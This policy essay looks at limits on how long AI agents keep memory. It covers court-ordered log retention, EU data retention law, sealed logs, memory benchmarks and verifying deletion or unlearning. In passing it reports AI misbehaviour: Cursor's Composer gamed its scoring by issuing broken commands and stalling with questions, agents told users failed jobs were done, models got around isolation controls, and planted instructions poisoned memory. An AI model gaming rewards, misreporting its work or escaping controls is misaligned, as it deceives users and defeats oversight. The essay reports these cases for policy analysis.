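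### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

For several months in 2025, OpenAI had to keep most people's ChatGPT conversations, including ones they had deleted. The New York Times had sued the company in 2023 for using its articles to build AI models, and several other news organisations had joined the case. The plaintiffs wanted to know how often ChatGPT's answers reproduced their work. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. Simon Willison, a software developer, pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats.

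The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most developers who connect to OpenAI's models directly, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu versions. It also didn't cover developers whose contracts stop OpenAI from storing anything, which leaves no logs for an order to preserve.

OpenAI's general duty to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The company had to keep what it had already saved, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving new conversations from accounts linked to websites the news organisations had named. This narrower duty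 seems much easier to justify, because it covers accounts the news organisations had some reason to suspect.

OpenAI says it stored the preserved conversations in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could access, and only to meet legal obligations. ChatGPT therefore could not access a user's deleted chat, even though the company still had a copy. A law on agent memory would need a similar arrangement, but OpenAI is the only source on how well this one worked.

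The parties also fought over the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. In July 2025, the plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with personal details removed, then proposed to hand over only the conversations in that sample that involved the plaintiffs' work. The company argued in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the 20 million had nothing to do with the copying claims.

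The court ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million anyway, and a district judge upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that conversations unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. The judge thought the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a protective order protected users' privacy well enough. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

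In July 2026, the news organisations alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of relevant conversations or made them unsearchable, according to the CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement that O'Brien and Noveck quote in *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* (2026). A company could face similar accusations whether it kept or deleted an agent's log, so a law should specify when companies must delete logs and what suspends that duty.

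### Europe's phone and internet records

The EU's Data Retention Directive, adopted in 2006, made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years so that police could use them. Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework* lists the required records, including who contacted whom, when, for how long and from where. The directive didn't cover what people said or wrote.

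The EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive on 8 April 2014 in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim. But the records could together reveal a person's habits, movements and relationships, and the directive covered everybody, including people with no connection to any crime. It also didn't limit the authorities' access tightly enough or require a court to approve that access beforehand. Nor did it give objective criteria for choosing a retention period between six months and two years, or protect the data well enough against misuse.

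A law requiring companies to keep full logs of every agent would face the same objections, and the logs would reveal more than phone records do. Phone records might show that the pregnant guest had called a clinic, but Nadia's assistant has a written record of the pregnancy. The AI Act's logging duty is easier to defend because it covers only high-risk systems and events relevant to monitoring them.

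The EU still has no common replacement, and national rules differ, as Mildebrath and González Vidal describe in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (2026). Spain requires companies to keep certain records for 12 months, Italy in effect requires 72 months for investigations into organised crime and terrorism, and Germany no longer applies its general duty to retain traffic data. Most governments want a new EU law with a retention period of about a year, though at least one influential government has reservations. The European Commission planned to finish assessing the options in early 2026, but EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, reported in July that the Commission had not published the results.

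Data from the years when the directive applied suggest that a short retention period covers most investigations. About 90% of the records police requested were no more than six months old, and about 70% were no more than three. These figures probably understate the demand for older records, because police had little reason to request data that companies had already deleted. Some police forces also want longer periods for fraud and cybercrime, which are often discovered late. Memory poisoning could also be discovered late.

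It is less clear how much the records helped. In a 2020 study for the Commission, police couldn't say how often the records had been decisive. Mildebrath and González Vidal also cite a 2026 study of 11 countries, which found that crime fell a year or more after retention laws began. The cause seemed to be fear of surveillance, with extra arrests contributing little. Agent logs might similarly make companies more careful, but a company doesn't need to record every private detail to know that someone may check its work.

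The Court of Justice of the European Union may soon allow broader data retention if companies keep different categories of data separate. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, proposed this on 3 September in a case about a Belgian law, according to the court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026). Under strict conditions, he would let a country require companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data if a "genuinely watertight separation" prevented anyone from combining the categories. Szpunar thinks the Belgian law fails this test, and he criticises it for letting companies decide some of what they keep and for how long. His opinion isn't binding, and the judges haven't yet ruled.

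### A sealed log with an end date

Under the proposed compromise, an agent would lose its old notes, but a sealed log would survive for a limited time. Software outside the agent's control would copy each tool call, memory change and outgoing message to a separate system, where the agent couldn't read, alter or delete the copies. When a note expired, the software would remove it from the agent's memory, along with its search index entry and any summaries made from it. Staff could open the log only for a specific reason, such as a complaint, and the system would record who opened it. After six months, the software would erase the log too.

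This would respect the GDPR's storage limitation principle better than keeping everything, while giving the CNIL some of the traceability it wants from agents. Dividing the log, as Szpunar suggests for phone records, would also help. One part could hold technical events and the other the text of notes and emails. In Nadia's case, the technical part alone would show that the assistant saved a note on 2 March after reading an outside email, retrieved it on 20 May and then sent an attachment to the same outside address. This would give investigators a strong suspicion before they read anything about a guest.

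They would still need the text to confirm it. Szpunar's condition forbids combining categories at any time during the retention period, but investigating an agent depends on combining them. A law on agents would need an exception for particular incidents that gives investigators access only to the relevant entries. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests something similar, with redacted logs in the first report of an incident and fuller ones if investigators need them. Nadia would eventually need the guests' names anyway, to warn them.

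If a complaint arrived before the six months were up, the company could freeze the relevant part of the log until the investigation ended. European police already use a version of this called "quick freeze", ordering a company to preserve data it still has. Spain and Poland, for example, allow 90 days. A freeze could cover one assistant over a few months, which would affect far fewer people than the order against OpenAI did. But a freeze would be useless if nobody complained in time, so agents that handle money or medical records may need logs that are kept for longer than six months.

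### Who else would want the log?

A log of what thousands of assistants have read and done would attract hackers, police and anyone in a lawsuit with the company. The company might also want to train models on it. Encryption and short retention periods would reduce the damage from a breach. A law could also ban training on the log, since the information could otherwise end up in the weights of the next model.

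Lawsuits are harder to guard against. A company can promise to use a log only for safety, but the ChatGPT case suggests that an American court may order disclosure if the records are relevant. Congress could restrict such disclosure by statute, as it has for cockpit voice recordings, which litigants can obtain only if a judge decides they need them for a fair trial. The same test might suit agent logs, since a complete ban on disclosure would protect the company from people its agent had harmed.

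Companies could also keep fewer logs for agents that can do less. An assistant that only suggests recipes can't email anyone's medical details to a stranger, so a few days of logs would probably be enough. Nadia's assistant can act on her behalf without asking, so a fuller record is worth the risk to privacy.

### How the agent could read the log again

An agent with search tools doesn't need a memory feature to recover old information. If the log sits on the same disk as the agent's other files, an ordinary file search may find it. Claude Code, for instance, stores its transcripts on the programmer's own machine, so they would make a poor sealed log unless the software blocked the agent from opening them. A very capable agent might get past even that barrier. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them, although they were looking for security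 flaws at the time.

People could also let the information back in by accident. If an investigator emails Nadia an extract from the log, her assistant may read it in her inbox and save the planted instruction again. Investigators are likely to use AI to search long logs, and the planted instruction could mislead that AI. Extracts should therefore be kept where the original agent can't open them, and the AI that reads them shouldn't be able to send messages or write to any other agent's memory.

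Developers could test the seal with a method from Al-Tawaha and colleagues, who planted unique fake credentials to see whether agents would reveal them. A tester could put similar strings only in the log, give the agent tasks for which old records would be useful, and search its messages, files and memory for the strings. Finding one would prove that the seal leaks, but finding none would be weaker evidence that it holds, because the agent might later discover a route to the log that it had no reason to look for during the test.

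## What would users and companies lose if agents remembered less?

A sealed log would preserve the evidence of what an agent did, but the agent could no longer work from its old notes. In tests, agents that lose information partway through a job often fail it, but agents that keep a limited number of notes from earlier jobs do almost as well as agents that keep everything. The commercial cost is harder to measure. A year of memory gives a customer a reason to stay, so deleting it could make that customer more likely to leave.

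### Where the 39% figure comes from

Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* announced two features for developers in September 2025. The memory tool lets Claude save notes in files and read them in later sessions. Context editing clears old tool results, such as web pages the agent has finished with, out of the context window. On an internal Anthropic test of complex searches, the two features together improved performance by 39%, and context editing alone improved it by 29%. A caption in *Agent memory* (Rijo, 2026), an explainer for the marketing industry, credits memory with the 39% gain, but that figure includes the effect of context editing.

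Most of the gain therefore came from removing text. If an agent completed 100 of 200 searches with neither feature, it would complete 129 with context editing and 139 with both, so adding the memory tool would improve on context editing alone by about 8%. Anthropic didn't report a result for the memory tool alone. The tool might have helped more on its own, since context editing may already provide some of the same benefit.

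Even the last ten searches may not have depended on memory between tasks. An agent can save a finding just before context editing clears the page it came from, then read the note an hour later during the same search. Anthropic recommends this use for research. A law requiring agents to delete their notes at the end of each task would leave this benefit intact.

### Forgetting in the middle of a job

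Context editing works because it waits until the context window is nearly full and then removes stale material. Less careful deletion does a lot of damage. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (2026), researchers deleted parts of a programming agent's history while it was still working. The agent solved 69 tasks when the software waited before deleting a quarter of the history, but only 31 when it deleted the same share immediately. When the software immediately deleted all the output from the agent's tools, the agent never saw the contents of the files it was supposed to repair, and it solved 14.

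A law could avoid this by leaving the context window alone until the session ends. But many jobs last longer than one session. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 701 tasks that agents have to complete over several sessions. In one type, an agent buys a camera in the first session and has to choose a compatible lens in a later one. If the law required everything to be wiped between sessions, the agent would have to guess which camera it had bought.

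The tests didn't include an agent with no memory, so they don't measure how much users and companies would lose under such a law. Adding a memory system helped on some tasks but didn't guarantee success. One OpenAI model completed 6% of the multi-session web searches with the full history in its context window and 28% with a simple keyword search over that history. On the shopping tasks, it completed 1% with the full history and none with any of the memory systems.

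These results are a reason for the law to let an agent keep its notes for as long as a project lasts. Somebody would then have to decide when a project ends. "Plan the Martins' wedding" ends soon after the wedding, but "help run my catering company" might never end, and a developer could use a project that broad to keep everything. The law could require users to name each project and set a maximum period for any that stays open.

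### Facts from earlier jobs

Other tasks are unrelated except that one needs a fact from another. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on such tasks in customer support, IT maintenance and personal assistance. For example, a customer and an agent agree on a partial refund in one session. The agent has to pay it in a later session, but nobody repeats the amount and the agent can't look it up.

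Agents without memory failed all of these tasks, as the researchers intended. Agents with memory completed 55% to 100% of the simplest ones, depending on the subject and the memory system. Agents without memory completed 83% to 100% of the tasks that didn't depend on an earlier session.

The loss from forgetting depends on how often a job needs an old fact. If 10 of an agent's 100 jobs need one, and memory lets it complete nine of those, then without memory it would complete at most nine fewer jobs. The loss would usually be smaller, because a user can repeat a fact such as a refund amount. That takes a minute, which is annoying if it happens every day but much less serious than a failed job.

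An agent can also learn from earlier jobs how to do new ones. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) gave an agent a series of simulated household chores and compared how it did when it kept no records of earlier chores, kept them all, or kept only the 50 most recent. The table shows how many chores it completed in each case.

| Memory | 100 chores (average of two runs) | 200 chores | 50 new chores after practice |
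|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86 | 182 | 39 |
| Latest 50 records | 96 | 190 | 48 |
| Everything | 97.5 | 192 | 47 |

The differences between the last two rows are too small to mean much. Having some memory mattered far more than having all of it. Keeping the latest 50 records also cut the agent's average on the 50 new chores from about 21 steps with no memory to about 11. A company that had to run stateless agents might therefore pay for nearly twice as many steps on jobs like these.

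This is the most encouraging result for a limit because the software actually deleted the old records. But household chores resemble one another, so 50 records probably cover most of them. A caterer who handles one kosher wedding a year would lose more, just as the search-log research suggested that rare queries are affected most. The cap also limited the number of records, not their age, and Reddy tested only one model.

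### When experience goes out of date

An agent can do worse with old experience than with none. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) had agents use a calendar, a task list and an email program, then changed a detail without telling them. In one case, they renamed the calendar's "attendees" field to "guests". Agents that had used the old version often kept writing "attendees", even though they could see the current definition, which listed "guests". The calendar accepted the request but saved an event with nobody invited.

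The researchers also tested changes that the documentation didn't explain, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. Agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time. Those with up-to-date experience always succeeded, and those with outdated experience succeeded 23% of the time. If p is the chance that a tool has changed since the agent last used it, the success rate with experience is:

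100 × (1 − p) + 23 × p = 100 − 77p

This stays above 63 as long as p is below about 0.48. By this measure, an agent should keep its experience unless nearly half of its tools have changed, so this result would be a poor argument for a strict retention limit.

When the documentation was complete, however, agents with no experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of tasks, so up-to-date experience could add at most 12 percentage points. Outdated experience reduced success to between 26% and 49%. The failures were hard to notice, because in 347 of 348 failed runs the agent told the user that the job was done.

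A 90-day limit would remove some outdated experience, but a tool could change the day after an agent learned to use it. Deleting notes about a tool whenever the tool changes would make more sense. In Xu and colleagues' tests, telling the agents about an update barely helped. Making them check their results worked, but it more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

### Can an agent forget without getting worse?

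Some developers already make agents forget to save storage and reduce clutter. Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, give each memory a strength that fades over time:

strength after t days = starting strength × exp(−λ × t^β)

Here λ sets how fast the memory fades and β sets the shape of the curve. Important memories have a lower λ, and using a memory strengthens it again. An unimportant, unused memory loses half its strength in about five days in the short-term store, or 11 days in the long-term store. The software deletes memories that become too weak.

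FadeMem used 45% less storage than systems that deleted nothing and scored slightly higher than the best of them on questions that required combining several facts (29.4 against 28.4). After 30 simulated days, it still had 82% of the critical facts, compared with 78% for that system. However, when the researchers stopped it from merging related memories, its score fell from 29.4 to 13.6. A law that made companies delete every summary along with its sources could therefore remove much of the benefit. FadeMem might also miss a fixed deletion deadline, since a memory in regular use may never fade.

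The system in Li and Li's *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) hides outdated facts without deleting them. If a user changes jobs, it leaves out the old employer when the user asks about work today, but can bring it back if the user asks where they worked before. When the system didn't hide replaced facts, accuracy fell by 23 to 33 percentage points on three sets of questions. This supports a limit on using old information more than a limit on storing it. The system keeps the whole archive, so it would violate a retention limit, and a system that deleted the old employer couldn't answer the question about where the user worked before.

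Even selective deletion can remove information people need. In *FSFM*, Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested forgetting on records from an assistant at China Mobile, a phone company. They report that memory efficiency improved by 30% while the system kept "more than 70%" of the high-value content. They call this an optimal balance, but it could mean losing nearly 30% of the content that mattered most to the business.

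All of these systems choose what to forget based on how useful or current it is, whereas a legal deadline depends only on its age. In *Forgetful but Faithful*, Alqithami (2025) simulated six forgetting methods and got the best overall results from a hybrid of several, which beat simply deleting the oldest memories. A legal cap on the size of an agent's memory would let developers use such methods to decide what to delete first, while a deadline would give them much less choice.

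### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remember

The main assistants now remember much more than users ask them to. Like ChatGPT, Google's Gemini keeps a list of saved information and can refer to past chats, according to Rijo. Claude keeps a separate memory for each project and shows users a summary they can edit. All three have a temporary or incognito mode that adds nothing to memory.

Companies have also stopped treating memory as an extra for paying customers. OpenAI started testing it in ChatGPT in February 2024 and gave it to free users that September. Anthropic made Claude's memory free in March 2026, according to *Sonnet 4.6, New Constitution, Memory & Context Editing* (2026). Gangwar (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that when OpenAI rebuilt its background memory process in June, it started with Plus and Pro subscribers in the US and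 promised to include free users within weeks. Caswell (2026) warned in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that the resulting profile can include things the user never typed.

OpenAI says it uses past chats to improve future ones. Anthropic tells developers in its *Memory tool* documentation that agents can build up knowledge over time and read back only what they need, which keeps the context window clear for the current task. A law that still let agents keep memory for ongoing projects would preserve much of what Anthropic describes. It would take more away from assistants whose main appeal is that they remember their users.

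Users would also notice if a law covered all cross-session state. OpenAI's agent, ChatGPT Work, may stay signed in to a website after a task so that the user doesn't have to log in again, according to *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026). Free users can also have up to three scheduled tasks. Ending every login and scheduled task with the session would be safer in some ways, but the agent could no longer check something every morning while its user slept.

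Revenue from memory is hard to estimate when companies include it in a wider service. A stricter law would more directly hurt companies that sell agent memory as a product. Amazon sells it through its cloud business, and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, began a private trial of a similar product in April 2026.

### Changing assistants after a year

Suppose Nadia has used the same assistant in her catering business for a year, and a rival company offers one that is just as good for €10 less a month. Her current assistant has a record of which suppliers deliver late and how each regular client likes their quotes. She thinks it would take her ten hours to teach the new one, and she values her time at €30 an hour. Switching would therefore cost her €300 and save €120 a year, so she stays with her current assistant because she would need two and a half years to break even.

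New America's *AI Agents and Memory* calls this a "context flywheel". The more an agent learns about someone, the more useful it becomes and the harder it is to leave, so the person keeps using it and it learns more. Nadia might keep her assistant even if it became somewhat worse than its rivals.

Import tools make switching easier. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced one that brings a user's saved context into Claude from ChatGPT, Gemini and other assistants. If a similar tool cut Nadia's ten hours to two, switching would cost her €60 and pay off in six months. Companies have an obvious reason to offer such tools to new customers, but less reason to help existing ones leave.

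Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, compare switching agents to changing phone companies before customers had a right to keep their numbers. They expect AI companies to argue that an agent's conclusions about a user belong to the company. The GDPR gives people a right to take the data they have provided to another service, but it is less clear that this right covers what an agent has inferred about them.

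Memories are also harder to move than phone numbers because another agent may interpret them differently. Frazier and Joseph give an example in which the old agent notes that a user likes emails that get to the point, and the new one takes this to mean that the user doesn't care about politeness. They suggest that the old agent could answer the new one's questions during a handover, though a company might train its agent to give unhelpful answers.

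Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop in March, proposes keeping personal memory outside the assistants. A person would have one store from which different services could request information. Software between the store and the services would check what each service was allowed to see and send only what it needed for the current task. For example, a girl who changes maths apps could share only her maths progress with the new one. The person could withdraw access later, and a log would show who had read what.

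Earlier attempts at personal data stores never caught on, partly because they were hard to run and few services supported them. Amazon's cloud business, which helped organise the workshop, could earn money from hosting such stores. Even so, the design clearly improves safety in one way, by dividing memory by purpose, as the French and Spanish authorities recommend.

Portability also creates risks. If someone has planted a false instruction in Nadia's old assistant, an import tool could carry it into the new one. An old note could also get a new expiry date when it arrives. The workshop's report calls for every memory to include its origin and the time it was recorded. This information would help with both problems if the new company had to check it.

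A retention limit would also make it easier for Nadia to leave, since her assistant would have less for her to lose. But she would have to repeat old information whether she left or stayed. Portability would give her the same freedom to leave without the repetition, so a retention limit needs a safety reason to justify it. New America recommends both portability and retention limits. The limits would apply by default to health and financial information, and users could extend them. For sensitive settings such as medicine and law, it recommends modes with no memory.

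### Would a rule for every company help?

Voluntary limits have not lasted well. Yahoo lengthened its search logs to keep up with competitors, and Microsoft loosened its cap on Bing chats within days of a backlash. A company that limits memory when its competitors don't faces the same pressure.

Suppose two companies each offer an assistant with 100 customers, and 20 of each company's customers would switch to whichever assistant remembered more. If one company starts deleting notes after 90 days, it loses 20 customers to the other. If both delete notes, neither gains an advantage. Both might prefer safer agents with shorter memories, but neither wants to be the first to shorten its agent's memory. A law that bound them both would solve that problem.

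A legal limit on memory wouldn't remove all the pressure on companies to offer it. Some customers might use their assistants less or cancel their subscriptions, and others might switch to software they can run on their own machines, such as OpenClaw. Companies would also still compete to seem to remember the most under the rule, perhaps by turning old notes into summaries that the law didn't clearly cover.

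A uniform limit on agents' memory could also help the largest companies. An agent that can search its user's mailbox can recover the information in a deleted note, and Google already provides many people's email and calendars. A small company's assistant that had only its own notes would have nothing to search once they were deleted. The rule would be fairer if it also limited what an agent could look up, or if users could give a small company's assistant the same access to their email.

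### Who would lose most?

Most people could cope with a 90-day limit by repeating themselves occasionally. People with long projects would find it harder, especially if they set the work aside for several months. A novelist who comes back to a draft after a year may not remember why she and the assistant cut a character, and the assistant could no longer tell her.

Even a user who chose deletion can regret it later. Frazier and Joseph describe someone who tells an agent to forget their peanut allergy for privacy reasons. Months later, having forgotten that request, the user ends up in hospital after eating a lunch the agent ordered.

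People with dementia or a brain injury may lose the most. If a note is deleted, other users can tell the assistant again, but these users may no longer know what it said. An assistant that remembers when they last took their tablets, or which neighbour has a spare key, could help them live alone for longer. Stanford HAI similarly argues that patients suffer when they have to keep repeating their medical history, but its examples are invented, so they don't show whether a portable memory improves anyone's health.

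An exemption for facts that a user has explicitly asked the agent to keep, like California's for preferences, would deal with many of these cases. The law shouldn't make the user renew the request every 90 days, because a person with dementia may forget to do that too. A relative or carer could review the saved facts for them, and might also notice if the agent had the wrong dose.

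## Can a limit on memory be enforced?

Enforcement is easiest when a large provider stores an agent's memory on its own servers, because a regulator can demand to inspect those servers. Even then, a deleted note can survive in summaries, search indexes, backups and model weights, and nobody outside the company can reliably confirm that information is gone from a model. Agents that people run on their own computers are much harder to police. A law could influence these agents through default settings, employers and the businesses the agents deal with, but it couldn't stop a determined owner from keeping old notes.

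### Following one deletion through a provider's systems

Suppose a large provider stores the memory of Nadia's catering assistant, and Tom asks her company to erase everything about his knee surgery. The assistant's own note should be erased first, but a "delete" command may only hide it. *Verifiable Memory* (2026) describes a design in which a deleted entry no longer appears in ordinary searches, but its content can still be inspected. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) found that mem0, an open-source memory program, copies the text of a deleted memory into a separate history table.

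Some agents can't delete a note when a user asks them to. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested requests that users made in ordinary conversation. A-MEM, the system that links related notes, can overwrite a note but never delete one. Requests to replace a fact succeeded almost everywhere, but A-MEM kept most of the information that users asked it to delete.

An auditor with access to the provider's database could search for the exact text of Tom's note. The search would have to cover the raw files on the disk as well as the current entries, because many databases mark a deleted entry's space as free without wiping it.

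Summaries are harder to find because a model may have reworded the original. Ameur and colleagues planted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a language model summarize the conversations and extract facts from them. They then deleted the messages that contained the secrets. Someone who obtained all the files could still recover 70 of the secrets, or at least their subjects. Next, they encrypted each item with its own key and destroyed the keys to the original messages. This made the messages' remains on the disk unreadable, but 67 secrets still leaked because the model had copied them into other memories.

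The search index is another copy. In a smaller run with 35 secrets, the researchers restored embeddings that the software had only marked as deleted. For 26 of the secrets, the restored embeddings were enough to pick the true sentence out of 100 candidates. An auditor who searched the index for Tom's name would find only numbers, so the provider would need a record linking each embedding to its source.

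If Nadia's purchasing agent belongs to another company, the first provider can't delete that agent's copy. The GDPR requires the company responsible for the data to tell recipients about an erasure unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. An auditor could confirm that the company sent the notice, but would have to visit the recipient to see whether anyone acted on it.

When European authorities examined data erasure, they found that backups were one of the most common problems. Destroying an encryption key can avoid this problem because it makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including those in backups. An auditor would then need to check how the provider manages its keys, which is a smaller job than searching years of backups.

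### Keeping track of what came from what

Ameur and colleagues built a system called Linera to delete the summaries as well. It encrypts each memory with a key calculated from the keys of everything the model was reading when it wrote that memory. Once the software destroys the key to Tom's email, it can no longer calculate the key to the assistant's note, or to any later summary that drew on the note. In the tests, Linera leaked none of the 71 secrets. DeLLM, the system in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), also relies on a record of where each memory came from.

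The drawback is that Linera deletes every memory the model wrote while Tom's email was in view, including those that have nothing to do with Tom. If users delete a random share p of their messages, and each memory depends on f messages, then:

share of memories lost = 1 − (1 − p)^f

Deleting 1% of messages removes about 4% of memories when each memory depends on four messages, and 63% when each depends on 100. In the larger experiment, users deleted 1% of messages. A model that summarised whole sessions and reread its earlier summaries lost 73% of its memories, while a model that wrote notes from four messages at a time lost 3.8%.

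Those losses cut the first model's score on questions about information that nobody had deleted from 27.8 to 13.8. The score recovered to 27.9 once the model had rewritten the lost summaries from the surviving material. The smallest model in the study answered better with short windows than with whole sessions, so a provider might be able to make deletion easier without lowering the quality of answers.

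A retention limit deletes messages in order of age, so the formula doesn't apply directly, but long chains of summaries would cause a similar problem. Suppose the law makes each summary inherit the date of its oldest source, and today's summary draws on one that covers a conversation from 89 days ago. Under a 90-day limit, the developer would have to delete today's summary tomorrow. Developers could avoid this by writing memories only from recent messages, which would also make the deletions easier to audit.

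Linera protects Tom against someone who steals the files after the deletion, but not against a provider that copied the keys beforehand. Ameur and colleagues assume that the attacker has not seen the keys before the deletion, which is reasonable for a thief but not for the company that runs the system. An auditor could confirm from the code that it destroys keys, but would have to trust that the company hadn't kept a copy.

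### Facts that an agent can work out again

Even completely deleting Tom's email might not remove all evidence of his surgery. The calendar could still show that he postponed a tasting, asked for a chair at the next meeting and gave a hospital as his address for a week. A good deal can be inferred from these entries together, even though none of them mentions his knee.

In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could still identify deleted secrets, using 456 secrets in simulated conversations lasting one to three months. They tried five memory designs with four models and deleted every message that stated a secret, along with anything the software had derived from it. They then gave a model the related records that survived and asked a multiple-choice question about the secret. It answered correctly 85% to 99% of the time. After the same model chose ten more messages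 to delete, it still answered correctly 39% to 76% of the time.

These figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The researchers wrote a trail of clues for every secret, while many real secrets leave fewer traces. They also gave the model the surviving clues, so it did not have to search for them.

The experiment also shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on questioning the assistant. In one setup, after the extra deletions, the assistant answered only 7.5% of the questions using its own search. When the same model was given the surviving clues directly, it answered 41.4%. The search had missed information that was still stored. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting", when an old record falls so far down the search results that the agent no longer finds it, and a better search tool could make such a record retrievable again.

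A retention limit has an advantage here over erasure on request, because all the calendar entries expire in turn and nobody has to judge which ones hint at Tom's surgery. It may still be possible to infer the surgery for a few weeks after the email is deleted, until the last clue is deleted too.

### Checking that a model has unlearned something

If the provider trained a model on Tom's email, deleting files won't remove the email's influence on the weights. The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the email, which *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) calls infeasible for large language models. Developers therefore use unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights so the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. The paper warns of "shallow unlearning", in which a model seems to have forgotten the data but still contains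 it.

*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) divides the available checks into those that examine a model's responses and those that examine its internal parameters. Checking responses is easier because the auditor only has to ask questions, but the company controls the answers. Ding and colleagues cite research in which a dishonest provider kept the data and still passed the check.

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed how easy it can be to fake the removal of training data from models that classify images. For particular images, they left the model untouched and added a filter in front of it. If an auditor submitted one of those images, the filter returned the answer for a similar image that the model had never trained on. For a whole category, they changed only the model's final layer. These tricks succeeded about 97% of the time against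 checks based on the model's answers.

Zhou and colleagues then built a check of the model's internals. It runs the original and the supposedly unlearned model on the deleted images and on others that the company was allowed to keep. It measures which internal units respond, how far each image's internal representation has moved, whether the model still groups the image with the same neighbours, and whether the image still fits among others of its kind. To pass, at least two of these four measures must change more for the deleted images than for the rest. The check was right about 95% to 99% of the time and rejected more than 99% of the fakes.

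An auditor would need both models and special software that exposes their internal numbers, so the company would have to cooperate and keep the original model until the audit was over. A successful check would cover only the copy the auditor examined, since the company could give its customers a different model.

Language models have a further problem, which is that a company can train for the audit. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, studied evidence that a provider could offer to a user who had requested deletion. For each answer, they calculated:

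G = average over the answer's tokens of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

Here p is the probability that each model gives to a token. If the original model gave every token of a sentence from Tom's email a 50% chance and the new one gives it 0.5%, G is about 4.6. If the probabilities are unchanged, G is zero. A provider can cite high values of G for the deleted data and values near zero for everything else.

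Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven unlearning methods on four requirements. Each method had to make the model forget the data, preserve its other knowledge, produce evidence of the deletion, and avoid revealing to outsiders that anyone had requested it. No method met all four, and ten failed to preserve the model's other knowledge well enough.

The proposed solution improves the scores but would be a weak basis for a law. Where a method produces too little evidence, the solution trains the model further to increase G on the deleted data, so a high score partly reflects training for the test. The original model then drafts each reply, and software rejects drafts that reveal the deleted material. This is hard to call erasure, because the provider keeps using the model that learned the data.

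A rule that kept old notes out of training would be easier to check than one that required models to unlearn them. An auditor could compare the dates in the provider's training records with the retention limit. The records might be incomplete, but the auditor wouldn't have to prove that a model's parameters no longer contain information from the notes.

### Products that learn from their users

Most assistants don't change their weights during a conversation. In early 2026, Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reported that leading developers froze their models' weights at release, and that Claude remembered users by storing information in a separate database. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes continually updating the weights as a harder step, partly because a company has to be able to detect bad data and reverse its effects. It predicts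 that such updates will appear first in busy services where users' reactions give clear feedback.

Cursor's code editor is one such service. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' reactions into a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. For the model that suggests code as a programmer types, Cursor reports that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next one takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

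With a new version of Composer every five hours, an auditor who spent a week testing one could finish more than 30 versions behind. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who warned that if a model keeps learning after release, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. Because each version builds on the last, Cursor could remove one user's contribution exactly only by returning to the version before that user's data arrived and repeating all the later training without it.

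The weights can also store bad lessons, as notes can. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer issued a command that didn't work. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a bad score. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Jackson and colleagues noticed the second habit because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code. They fixed both habits by changing how they scored the model, and deleting old conversations would not have corrected either.

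Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If a company stored what its model learned from each customer in a separate add-on, without changing the main weights, it could remove what the model learned from one customer by deleting that customer's add-on. An auditor could confirm that the file was gone far more easily than test whether a shared model had unlearned one customer's data.

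### How old information comes back

Users can restore what an agent has forgotten without breaking a retention limit. On day 85, Nadia could ask her assistant to write a handbook on all her regular clients. She could then save it with her other documents and upload it on day 100, after the assistant has deleted its notes. The provider would have complied with the law, and so would Nadia, who is entitled to keep a document about her own business.

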